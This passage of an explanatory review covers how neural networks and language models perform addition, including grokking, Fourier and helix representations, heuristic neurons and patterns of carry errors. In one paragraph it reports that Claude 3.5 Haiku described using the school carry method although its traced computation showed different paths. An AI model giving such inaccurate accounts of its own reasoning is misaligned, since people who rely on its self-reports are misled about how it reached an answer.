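Memorization becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store every new pair. The general procedure already covers new pairs, so it is equally efficient for 5,000 pairs and 10,000. Above some critical number of training pairs, the procedure is therefore more efficient than memorization. If the network also learns the procedure more slowly, it memorizes first and switches to the procedure later. This delayed switch is called grokking.

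To check the claim about weight size, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize. These networks needed larger weights to reach a given score as the number of training pairs grew. In networks that used the general procedure, the size of the training set did not affect how large the weights had to be.

The theory also predicted, before anyone had reported it, that a network that has learned the procedure should lose it if training continues on too few pairs, because memorization becomes more efficient again. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it ungrokking. When they cut the training set below a critical size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero. The reduced training set left out most of the table but contained no contradictory examples. The critical size was the same for different strengths of weight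 decay, as the theory also predicts.

Near the critical size, the two circuits can coexist. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy on unseen pairs, 83 per cent in one case. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of these would have generalized fully with more training. Even so, a network can spend millions of training passes as a mixture of lookup table and algorithm, and during that time it would be inaccurate to label it as only one of them.

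The main gap in this explanation is that grokking can also occur without weight decay. The division network that took nearly a million steps was trained without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suggest that ordinary training may also favor efficient circuits, but more weakly. The networks of Nanda and colleagues, however, grokked only with weight decay or another technique that discourages overfitting.

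In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) removed the delay by redesigning the network. When every internal vector had to keep the same length, accuracy on training and unseen pairs rose together from the start. This fits the idea that memorization depends on large weights and activity. But under the same constraint, networks failed to generalize at all on rearrangements of five objects, so the constraint helps only if it suits the task. Making attention uniform also removed the delay. Yildirim describes the pizza procedure as largely memorization. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Zhong and colleagues, who found the procedure in networks with constant attention and showed that it computes sums.

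Delayed generalization, or grokking, also occurs outside algorithmic tasks. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains it by a mismatch between how training loss and test loss vary with the overall size of the weights, and demonstrates it in tasks with images, language and molecules. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it even in linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. A late jump in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network has discovered an algorithm. The evidence for an algorithm in modular addition comes from the weights and the ablations.

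### False answers and other ways of training

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how networks handle incorrect sums in the training data. They trained two-layer networks on 80 per cent of the table and replaced a tenth of the training answers with random numbers.

| Weight decay | Correct training answers | Random training answers | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
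| None | All reproduced | All reproduced | None right |
| 0.0001 | Nearly all reproduced | Nearly all reproduced | Nearly all right |
| 0.0005 | Reproduced | Forgotten | Mostly right |

The network without weight decay behaved like a lookup table. With a little weight decay, it seems to have combined an algorithm with a list of exceptions, much as English speakers add -ed to most verbs but remember "went". With more, the exceptions disappeared. At a weight decay of 0.001, training failed altogether. With the same design and data, changing only the weight decay can produce any of these outcomes.

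Wang and colleagues also tried to explain why the waves appear at all. They started from statistics of the training data, such as how often each answer goes with each input, whereas earlier theories began by breaking the weights down into waves and so presupposed that waves are the right description. In the modular addition table, going from one input to the next shifts every answer by one place, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such shifts. In their analysis, each frequency in a neuron grows almost independently of the others, and weight decay eliminates those that grow too slowly. The derivation assumes very small starting weights and mainly describes the early part of training.

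In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) tested whether the result depends on backpropagation, the standard training method, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 using many variants of backpropagation and alternatives to it. Every method that led to grokking produced the same Fourier procedure, and none produced the pizza algorithm. Several other methods, including two that replace part of the error calculation with fixed random numbers, fitted the training pairs, but their accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 passes.

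The number of neurons involved did vary with the training method. Standard training concentrated the procedure in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 first-layer neurons. When Sager and colleagues gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal, the figure was 254, with nearly the same accuracy. A circuit's size therefore depends on how the network trained as well as what it computes, so a compact circuit is not in itself a sign of an algorithm.

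When researchers find no algorithm in a network, they may have looked for it in the wrong form, as happened with multiplication. Networks also grok multiplication modulo a prime number, but Fourier analysis of their weights showed a mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a different and less comprehensible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this mixture to the analysis. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴. The exponents add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, so the product is 3³ = 27, which is 6 modulo 7, as is 5 × 4 = 20. If the analysis arranges the numbers by exponent instead of by size, a few clear frequencies appear, showing that the network is adding exponents.

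### A procedure for one finite table

The test pairs in these experiments are new combinations of numbers that appear in training. With 30 per cent of the pairs used for training, each of the 113 numbers appears about 34 times in first position and 34 times in second. The test is closer to SCAN's new combinations of familiar commands than to sums longer than any in training. Passing it rules out a lookup table of pairs, but the test doesn't cover numbers beyond these 113, for which the network has no symbols.

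The network also cannot use a different modulus without new training, because it has no input for the modulus and the value 113 is built into its angles and its list of answers. A person who understands clock arithmetic, by contrast, can switch from a 12-hour to a 24-hour clock on request. Even a new operation with the same modulus can be difficult. In experiments by Sager and colleagues, a network that had learned addition in the standard way needed 640 further passes to learn subtraction, compared with 1,410 for a new network. But it needed 1,800 to learn multiplication, compared with 1,200 for a new network.

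The explanation also took much manual work, even though the network was tiny and was trained on a single task with a known mathematical structure. Pretrained language models also represent numbers partly with periodic features, but they use much else besides.

Like column addition, the procedure looks up the parts and then computes the answer from them. The network gets the cosine of an angle for the number 5, for example, from its embedding instead of calculating it. Training fills in the embedding for each number separately, so a number that never appeared in training would have no useful entry. With five frequencies, the embedding has to supply a cosine and a sine for each frequency, which makes ten values per number and 1,130 in all, compared with 12,769 for a table of every answer.

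## How language models add small numbers in one step

Unlike the networks trained only on modular addition, a large language model learns to add from ordinary text, with the same weights it uses for grammar and geography. The simplest case to study is a sum such as 36 + 59, because each number and the answer can be a single token. Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, have one token for every whole number up to 999. When the answer is a single token, the model has to produce it in one pass through its layers, without writing out any steps.

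A table of sums of small numbers would easily fit into any of these models, so comparing the table's size with a model's capacity cannot rule out lookup. The evidence has to come from inside the network, and the first researchers to look there gave accounts that seemed incompatible, even for the same models.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* covers four models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion weights. Each prompt had four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", and used numbers up to 300 and one of the four basic operations. To locate the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts that each model answered correctly.

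The researchers used activation patching, for example by copying a component's activations from the run on "21 + 17 =" into the run on "226 − 68 =". A component mattered if this made the original answer, 158, less likely or the other prompt's answer, 38, more likely. In the smaller Llama model, the first multilayer perceptron adds numerical information to the representation of each number, such as that it ends in 8. A few attention heads copy this information to the equals sign, six of them for addition and 20 for multiplication. Multilayer perceptrons in the second half of the network then produce the answer, which a probe could read starting at about layer 16 of 32.

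To check that they had found the whole circuit, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with averages and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything averaged) / (full model − everything averaged)

The measure is the average ratio of the model's score for the right answer to its highest score for any token. The circuit reached 0.96, which means that the right answer stayed at or near the top. This is not an accuracy of 96 per cent, because when another token outscores the right answer, the ratio falls below 1 but can still be close to it.

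High faithfulness required only about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers, or 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each operation. Roughly 45 per cent of these were specific to that operation. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for all pairs of numbers and sorted the patterns into types.

| Type of heuristic | Example of what activates a neuron |
|---|---|
| Range | The result lies between 150 and 180 |
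| Remainder | The second number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The result has a 6 in the tens place |
| Equal numbers | A number minus itself |
| Several results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

The neuron in the first row helps with 226 − 68 by raising the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, including the correct answer, 158. Other neurons pass a fact about one of the numbers, such as its size, to later layers instead of directly raising the score of any answer.

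Of the important neurons, 91 per cent matched at least one type of heuristic. A neuron counted as a match if its strongest responses overlapped by at least 60 per cent with the prompts that fit the heuristic. This threshold is strict for a narrow heuristic, but a neuron with no preference would already reach about 50 per cent for "the first number is even", so the ablations are better evidence than the classification.

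In one experiment, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of heuristic. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit the heuristic, and by less on other prompts. It did not fall further because neurons often failed to respond to prompts that fit their pattern, and because other heuristics still supported the right answer. In another experiment, they used only the numbers and the correct result to predict which neurons a prompt would depend on. Switching off those neurons reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of others.

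Prompts that the model got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons, on average, than those it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of heuristics. On the prompts it got wrong, however, the neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support.

In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics accumulated gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, and ablating them sharply reduced accuracy in every saved version tested. On average, 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution at each stage came from neurons that were still in use at the end of training. There is no sign of a late switch from memorized answers to a procedure, as in grokking, although an earlier mechanism could have disappeared before step 23,000, when the model was still poor at arithmetic.

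Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of many memorized rules that falls between a robust algorithm and a memorized list of sums. They acknowledge that because people chose the types of heuristic, they would miss any pattern nobody thought of and might miss a larger structure to which the separate neurons belong.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such a structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They started from how a model represents a single number. When they gave GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied Fourier analysis to its activity, they found waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Another part of the activity grew steadily with the number. They added a wave with a period of 100 and described each number a by nine values:

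a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A point that goes around a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, the shape of a corkscrew. A circle with period 10 represents a number's last digit, and one with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones.

To test whether the model uses this structure, they ran it on one sum and replaced its activity for the first number with the nine-value description of a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 from copying the model's full activity. A nine-term description based on powers of the number raised it by only 3.1.

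In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the equals sign. Multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and those in later layers convert it into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use a form of the clock procedure found in the modular-addition networks.

Adapting the score from the modular-addition networks to these four periods shows why it helps to have several. Each circle contributes a cosine, which equals 1 if the candidate lands on the same point as the right answer, and the four cosines count equally. For 36 + 59, some candidates score as follows.

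| Answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 100 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The circles with short periods clearly separate 95 from 96, which sit almost at the same point on the circle with period 100. Only the circle with period 100 clearly separates 95 from 105. No circle separates 95 from 195, so the model needs the straight-line part of the helix or some other signal of size to tell them apart.

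The account is incomplete because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the model combines the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum. The modular-addition networks showed that circles are compatible with different procedures, such as the clock and the pizza. Similarly, if a model represents numbers as helices, almost any method that finds the right sum, including a bag of heuristics, could produce the helix of that sum. The helix of the sum also had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be one method among several.

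The waves alone are even weaker evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, recurrent networks and classical word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. But only some of these systems arranged the waves so that a simple classifier could read off a number's remainder. Models could learn this arrangement from how numbers occur in ordinary text, without being trained on addition.

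The two studies also tested different behaviour, even when both used GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99 and added instructions to the prompt, and the model got 80.5 per cent of the sums right. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 without instructions, and it got 23 per cent right.

### Two estimates for 36 + 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) explains the method. Researchers train a second network to reproduce the model's calculation using units that are mostly inactive and tend to stand for one concept each. They then calculate how much each active unit, called a feature, contributes to later ones, and draw the main contributions as a graph from prompt to answer. The graph approximates the calculation and leaves part of it unexplained.

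The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. In the first, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. In the second, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two sum features give the answer, 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph showed the same two paths as before and no such sequence of steps. A model can learn to describe the school method from explanations in its training text even if it adds in a different way, so its description is poor evidence of how it found the answer.

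Two imprecise signals can give an exact answer because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the size path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. More generally, the correct sum is the number closest to the estimate that has the right last digit, as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. With an estimate of 92, 95 is 3 away and the next candidate, 85, is 7 away. The method needs no separate carry because the estimate of the whole sum already includes it.

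The estimate has to be fairly accurate. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten gives 40 + 60 = 100, which is exactly halfway between 95 and 105. Rounding to the nearest five changes each number by at most 2, so the estimate is never off by more than 4 and the method always works. For numbers up to 99, this takes a table of 21 × 21 = 441 rounded sums and another of 100 last-digit sums, which is much less to store than 10,000 separate answers. Claude's features don't have such sharp boundaries.

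The saving does not last as numbers get longer. For numbers up to 999, the table of rounded sums has 40,401 entries, and each further digit multiplies that by about 100. For 20-digit numbers, the estimate would still have to be correct to within 5, which is almost as hard as doing the whole sum. The last-digit path works for numbers of any length, but the size path needs either an ever larger table or a procedure for adding long numbers.

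The last-digit feature was also active outside written sums, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next item was the year of publication. Adding 1959 to the volume number gives that year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This result is hard to explain with a table of whole sums, because the prompt contained neither a plus sign nor the number 1959.

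### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came closest to reconciling the accounts. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and only later converts 14 into February, even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could have found the answer by moving around that circle.

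The evidence comes from patching activity between the two kinds of prompt. Copying the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as often as it normally gets such questions right. Copying in the other direction made the model complete an unrelated sum with 14. Sometimes it gave 114 instead. This error fits the table of scores above, because circles with periods up to 100 represent 14 and 114 identically.

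For questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October (10 + 20 = 30), the copied activity still contained the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. The wrong month alone would have suggested that the model could not add.

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the calculation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's perceptron. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer's perceptron reduced accuracy only to 86 per cent. The model used the same neurons, or a subset of them, for calculations with months, weekdays and hours.

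These neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One of the two neurons with period 2 responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. Without these two neurons, some of the probability moved from the right answer to the numbers just above and below it, which have the opposite parity.

Nikankin and colleagues would classify a neuron with period 2 as a heuristic about remainders, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark would count it as part of the circle with period 2. Both descriptions can be correct. Each neuron with period 5, for example, responds to some combinations of remainders and pushes the result in one direction on the circle. Together, the neurons' contributions add up to a direction that represents the remainder of the sum. Similarly, the last-digit path in Claude resembles a circle with period 10, and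 the size path serves the same function as the longer periods.

The study also partly explains how the model gets from the helices of the two numbers to the helix of the sum. Each neuron in this model multiplies two readings of its input. For questions about hours, one neuron multiplies a signal that the starting hour is a multiple of 5 by a signal that the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends on the starting point and another that depends on the amount to add. For ordinary sums, both readings depend on both numbers, and the details are less clear.

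The 28 neurons depend on the other layers, which were left intact in these experiments, to supply the numbers and produce the answer. When only these neurons were active in the layer's perceptron, most of the resulting errors involved two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues had probably missed some neurons with long periods. They studied only one model and did not work out how it converts sums into months.

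### What each layer contains

The layer 18 result roughly matches an earlier study of a closely related model. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on every layer of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Even in early layers, the probes could distinguish problems of the form a + b, b + a and a + a. By layer 19, they could decode the carries and the sum almost perfectly, and by about layer 28, each digit of the sum. The correct answer first became the most likely token between layers 23 and 31.

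Yan takes this order as evidence that the model computes the sum rather than recalling it from memory. The order does suggest that the model transforms the problem in stages, but the probes cannot show that it uses the carries. In column addition, a carry comes before the digit that depends on it, but here the carries and the sum became readable at about the same layer. The probe for the sum also needed only the last digit, because it had to distinguish ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509.

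### Whether the combination is an algorithm

Queloz and Beckmann call the shared circuit in Llama a general and reliable algorithm, but Claude's method for 36 + 59 a coalition of heuristics. The two methods differ less than these labels suggest. Queloz and Beckmann note that the Llama circuit also consists of parallel calculations that are ambiguous on their own. For example, 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19 on the circle with period 5.

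One reason to call both methods algorithms is that the rule for combining the parts is exact. If the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5, the sum must be right. Column addition, a standard example of an algorithm, also combines small tables with a rule for joining the results. Another reason is that the parts work for sums in general, not just for particular pairs of numbers. The same neurons add hours and months, and researchers can replace an intermediate sum with another and predict the answer.

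The case against calling these circuits algorithms is that an algorithm has to work for every input of its kind. These studies used numbers up to 99, 100 or 300, and the models made mistakes even within those ranges. All three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models had more trouble with larger numbers. Column addition works for numbers of any length because it reuses the same table in every column, but nobody has found anything in these circuits that would extend their estimates of size to ever larger numbers.

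Llama's method for adding small numbers can fairly be called an algorithm, in the same limited sense as the modular-addition procedure, which also covers one finite table. The term is too strong for addition in general. Nikankin and colleagues are right that the individual neurons are heuristics, but whether their conclusion that there is no algorithm holds depends on the range of sums considered.

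Evidence that the circuit changes with the length of the numbers supports the narrower reading. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) tested Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, on all 64 combinations of lengths from one to eight digits. Models in this family read and write numbers one digit at a time, so most answers took several steps. Different attention heads were important when the two numbers were equally long, when one had a single digit, and when neither was true.

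In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) measured how much the model's performance depended on each of its roughly 79,000 internal connections, then compared the resulting rankings between sums of different lengths. How many families the 64 kinds of sum fell into depended on how similar two circuits had to be to count as one. There was one family at a rank correlation threshold of 0.4 and about five at 0.6, and the number approached 64 at stricter thresholds. All the circuits therefore share some components, but no two are identical.

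Different circuits can add by the same method. Longer numbers put the digits in new places, so the heads that fetch them may change while the rest of the procedure stays the same. The model's accuracy is better evidence against a general procedure. Column addition would work equally well with the numbers in either order, but for some lengths, swapping them changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy was generally higher with the longer number first.

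A general procedure should also give the same answer when the numbers are written as words. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same additions and subtractions in digits and in words. The numbers had two or three digits, and some problems had three numbers. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent with digits. With words, it was 36.4 per cent in English, 17.9 per cent in Spanish and 6.8 per cent in Italian.

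For each model and format, de Varda and colleagues identified the 1 per cent of perceptron units that most affected the answer. In every model, English shared the most units with the circuit for digits, and models with more overlap usually did better in English. On individual problems, accuracy was close to zero when the circuit for digits was hardly active, while strong activity made a correct answer more likely but far from certain. A model may therefore contain a circuit that adds well and still fail because the problem doesn't activate it, much as Llama sometimes computed the right sum and then named the wrong month. De Varda and colleagues add that the overlap is not enough to tell which procedure the shared units carry out.

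## What errors in long addition reveal

The circuits for small sums produce an answer in one token. Longer sums take many tokens, and language models have made enough errors on them for researchers to study. A wrong answer may be a guess made without a stored entry, the answer to a neighbouring sum, or the result of a procedure that went wrong at one step. These causes are easier to tell apart in long sums.

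The correct answer to 4,263 + 3,547 is 7,810. Leaving out the carry from the last column gives 7,800, while shifting the first number one place to the left gives 42,630 + 3,547 = 46,177. With numbers this short, 7,800 could also come from a memorized sum of similar numbers, such as 4,253 + 3,547. But no training set contains a sum close to a random 50-digit one, so a model that copied whole memorized answers would get most of the digits wrong.

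### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) asked leading models, most of them from 2025, to add pairs of random numbers, with 100 pairs at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt asked for only the answer, although some of these models can reason in hidden text before they reply. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

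Two kinds of error account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places, which a random answer would do about 0.002 per cent of the time. In a close-carry error, the first wrong digit from the left is off by one because the model carried from a column to its right that adds up to 9, or failed to carry from one that adds up to 10, counting any incoming carry. The answer 7,800 above is an example.

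Misalignments and close carries together accounted for 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while the other two models' were mostly misalignments.

The misalignments seem to be related to how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so a 12-digit number fills four tokens exactly and a 13-digit number leaves one digit over. Its accuracy was significantly higher at lengths divisible by three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also appear to use three-digit groups, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which use one-digit tokens, typically shifted it by one. But the models with one-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens may help on balance and cause errors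 mainly when token lengths are mixed.

### One chance of error per borderline column

In the sum of two long random numbers, a column receives a carry about half the time. A column totals 9 if its digits sum to 9 without a carry (10 per cent of digit pairs) or to 8 with one (9 per cent), so about 9.5 per cent of columns total 9. By the same calculation, about 9.5 per cent total 10. A 100-digit sum therefore has about 19 borderline columns, which total either 9 or 10.

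Bie and colleagues propose that a model has the same chance p of an error at each of these columns, whatever happened at the others. With n borderline columns,

P(no carry error) = (1 − p)^n

With an independent 1 per cent chance of error in each column, the probability of getting all 19 columns right is 0.99^19, or about 83 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of error, it is about 38 per cent.

To test the proposal, they took sums with exactly 15 borderline columns, typically about 75 digits long, and set p to match each model's overall rate of carry errors. They then checked where the first error occurred. If errors are independent, the chance that the first one comes after i correct borderline columns is p(1 − p)^i. This formula fit Gemma 3 27B particularly well and the other models less closely, several of which made fewer errors than predicted at the last borderline column.

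A constant error rate also implies that doubling the length of a problem squares the accuracy. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested this on addition, on replacing every letter in a string with the next one, and on multiplying strings of quantum operators. Accuracy fell faster than a constant rate allows in all 19 combinations of model and task. One formula that fits their data is

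accuracy = exp(−β × N × α^(N − 1))

where N is the length, β is the basic error rate and α determines how quickly the rate grows. With β = 0.001 and α = 1.03, for example, accuracy is 81 per cent at length 50. A constant rate would then give 65 per cent at length 100, but the formula gives 15 per cent. Other formulas fit about as well, so the acceleration is better established than its exact form.

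The two findings are compatible. Bie and colleagues compared sums of similar length, and errors may be independent within such sums even if they become more frequent in longer ones. Hou and colleagues also put ten problems in each prompt and counted every kind of wrong answer, including misalignments. In their task with quantum operators, splitting each problem in two raised the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half the answers right, from about 80 to 136. This suggests length itself makes each step less reliable.

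### A carry rounded from an estimate

A model that writes a sum from the left needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, a small model with one token per digit, does this when it adds three ten-digit numbers. They describe what comes from the right of a column by a quantity they call the carry potential:

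potential = (sum of the next column)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + ...

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model estimates this potential with random noise and then rounds it down. In their best fit, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. A true potential of 0.95 is then one standard deviation below the threshold, so the model should carry by mistake about 16 per cent of the time. A potential of 1.51 is about ten standard deviations from either threshold, so an error is practically impossible. As predicted, the measured errors peaked near whole numbers and almost disappeared halfway between them. With five numbers to add, the fitted noise rose to 0.25, which would cause errors about 5 per cent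 of the time even at the halfway points.

This account also explains why carry errors in sums of two numbers cluster in columns that add up to 9 or 10. A column that adds up to 9 gives the next column a potential between 0.9 and 1, and one that adds up to 10 gives it a potential between 1 and 1.1. Both are close to the threshold. A column that adds up to 17 gives a potential of at least 1.7, which is well above it.

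When the model wrote a wrong digit, its final layer often still contained the information needed for the right one. On a test set where half the outputs were wrong, a probe identified the exact column sum, out of 28 possible values, 89 per cent of the time. Another probe identified the correct digit directly 95 per cent of the time, though on data that included many correct outputs.

Wen and colleagues used such probes to repair answers as the model wrote them. One probe read the last digit of the column sum and another read the carry potential. A program replaced the model's digit if no carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential could explain it. Accuracy per digit rose from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent, while prompting the model again lowered it to 79.9 per cent. The repair corrected about 30 per cent of the wrong digits and introduced errors in about 2 per cent of the right ones. The claim that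 the model "knows" the right digit therefore holds only for some of its errors.

Replacing each probe's output in turn with the true value showed that the carry is the weaker part. Accuracy was 96.0 per cent with the true carry and the probe's column sum, but only 90.5 per cent with the true column sum and the probe's carry.

The evidence that the potential causes the digit is less direct. Pushing the final layer's activity from a typical state with a carry of 1 towards one with a carry of 2 changed the output from 4 to 5, and borderline cases needed a smaller push. But the two states also differ in the digit the model is about to write, so the push may have changed the digit without changing the carry.

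### Multiplication errors follow other patterns

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested whether noisy rounding also explains errors in multiplication. They gave five small models almost 17,000 problems with numbers of up to four digits. When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two-digit numbers, the noisy-rounding formula predicted its error rates worse than a flat line did. One likely reason is that each column in multiplication adds several products, so the carry potential varies much more than in addition. It reaches 17 in 99 × 99.

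The wrong digits tended to be even when the right digit was even and odd when it was odd. This was true of 92.7 per cent of the model's 3,542 wrong tens digits, compared with about 44 per cent expected by chance. An 8 was thus more likely to become a 6 than a 7. But in the two highest columns, most errors were off by one.

Separate tracking of odd and even numbers would explain this, and the Llama circuit for small sums has neurons that do this. However, Bolton and colleagues did not examine the models' activity, and the Llama and Gemma models they tested kept parity no more often than chance. An error pattern in one model or operation is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism in another.

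### Which digits a network learns first

Column addition works from right to left. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers on sums of four numbers below 1,000 and found that the models learned the digits in the opposite order, from the thousands down to the units, even when they wrote the units digit first, which suits column addition.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the order to what the training data make easy to predict. A number's hundreds digit helps predict the thousands digit of the sum, since large numbers have large sums. Its units digit alone doesn't help predict the last digit of the sum, because the other units digits are random. The units digit becomes useful once the network has some information about the carry. For example, when two numbers are added, if one units digit is 2 and the units column produces a carry, the other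 units digit must be 8 or 9, so the sum ends in 0 or 1.

To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The networks then learned almost nothing about the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The same thing happened when the answers were correct but errors in the thousands digit did not count in training. Networks with ten times as many weights still learned the digits from left to right, and so did a pretrained model with a billion weights. Training on written-out column sums changed the course of learning, but the networks still did not learn the digits from right to left, as in column addition.

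However, a network need not compute digits in the order it learns them. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without written steps. The networks learned the outermost digits first and the middle ones, which depend on the most pairs of input digits, last. Yet the finished network used something like a carry, representing the carry into a column as an angle on a ring. Copying this activity from another problem changed the digit to match that problem's carry in up to 84 per cent of cases for one middle column. The experiment could not rule out that the activity might also represent the column's total including the carry.

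The best network got 89 per cent of products right when spaces separated the digits, while a network trained without spaces got 1 per cent. A space may give the network a position at which to prepare the next digit without also having to represent the previous one. Almost all the remaining errors in the middle digits were off by one.

### From a noisy procedure to a learned algorithm

Carry errors are concentrated after columns that add up to 9 or 10, which looks more like an imprecise estimate of everything to the right than column addition executed unreliably. Someone who forgets to carry can do so as easily after a column that adds up to 17 as after one that adds up to 10. Such an estimate is closer to the size estimate that Claude uses for 36 + 59 than to passing a carry from column to column.

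Misalignment errors are better evidence of a general method. The model pairs the wrong digits but adds each pair correctly, at least at the start of the answer, which suggests it can add whatever digits it retrieves. The small networks trained on long sums also had more trouble finding the right digits than adding them.

Noisy rounding does not explain every result either. It implies that sums like 9,999 + 1 should be among the hardest, because the carry potential is exactly 1 at every column. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, a 2026 study of the training that follows general text prediction, found the reverse in three versions of a model. They got 96.8 to 100 per cent of sums right when a carry ran through every column, but 65.6 to 73.8 per cent when the digits merely suggested a long run of carries. The models may have relied on the regular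 appearance of the long runs, which would be a heuristic.

The shape of the decline in accuracy does not show whether a model has learned a general procedure or a set of heuristics, although Barman and colleagues take a sudden collapse on longer inputs as a sign that a model has not learned the rule. The accelerating decline that Hou and colleagues measured could occur in either case, because a procedure could become harder to execute as the right digits become harder to find, and heuristics could become less accurate as the numbers become less familiar.

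Transformers can add more reliably than they usually learn to in training. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an adder directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models. In all ten sessions, the modified model made no errors on 100 sums at each length from 1 to 30 digits, even though the agent could run it only on sums of up to 12 digits. The larger of the original models, allowed to write out its steps, got 15 per cent of 15-digit sums right and none of the 20-digit ones. The errors therefore come from the method the model learned in training, since the same architecture can also add exactly.

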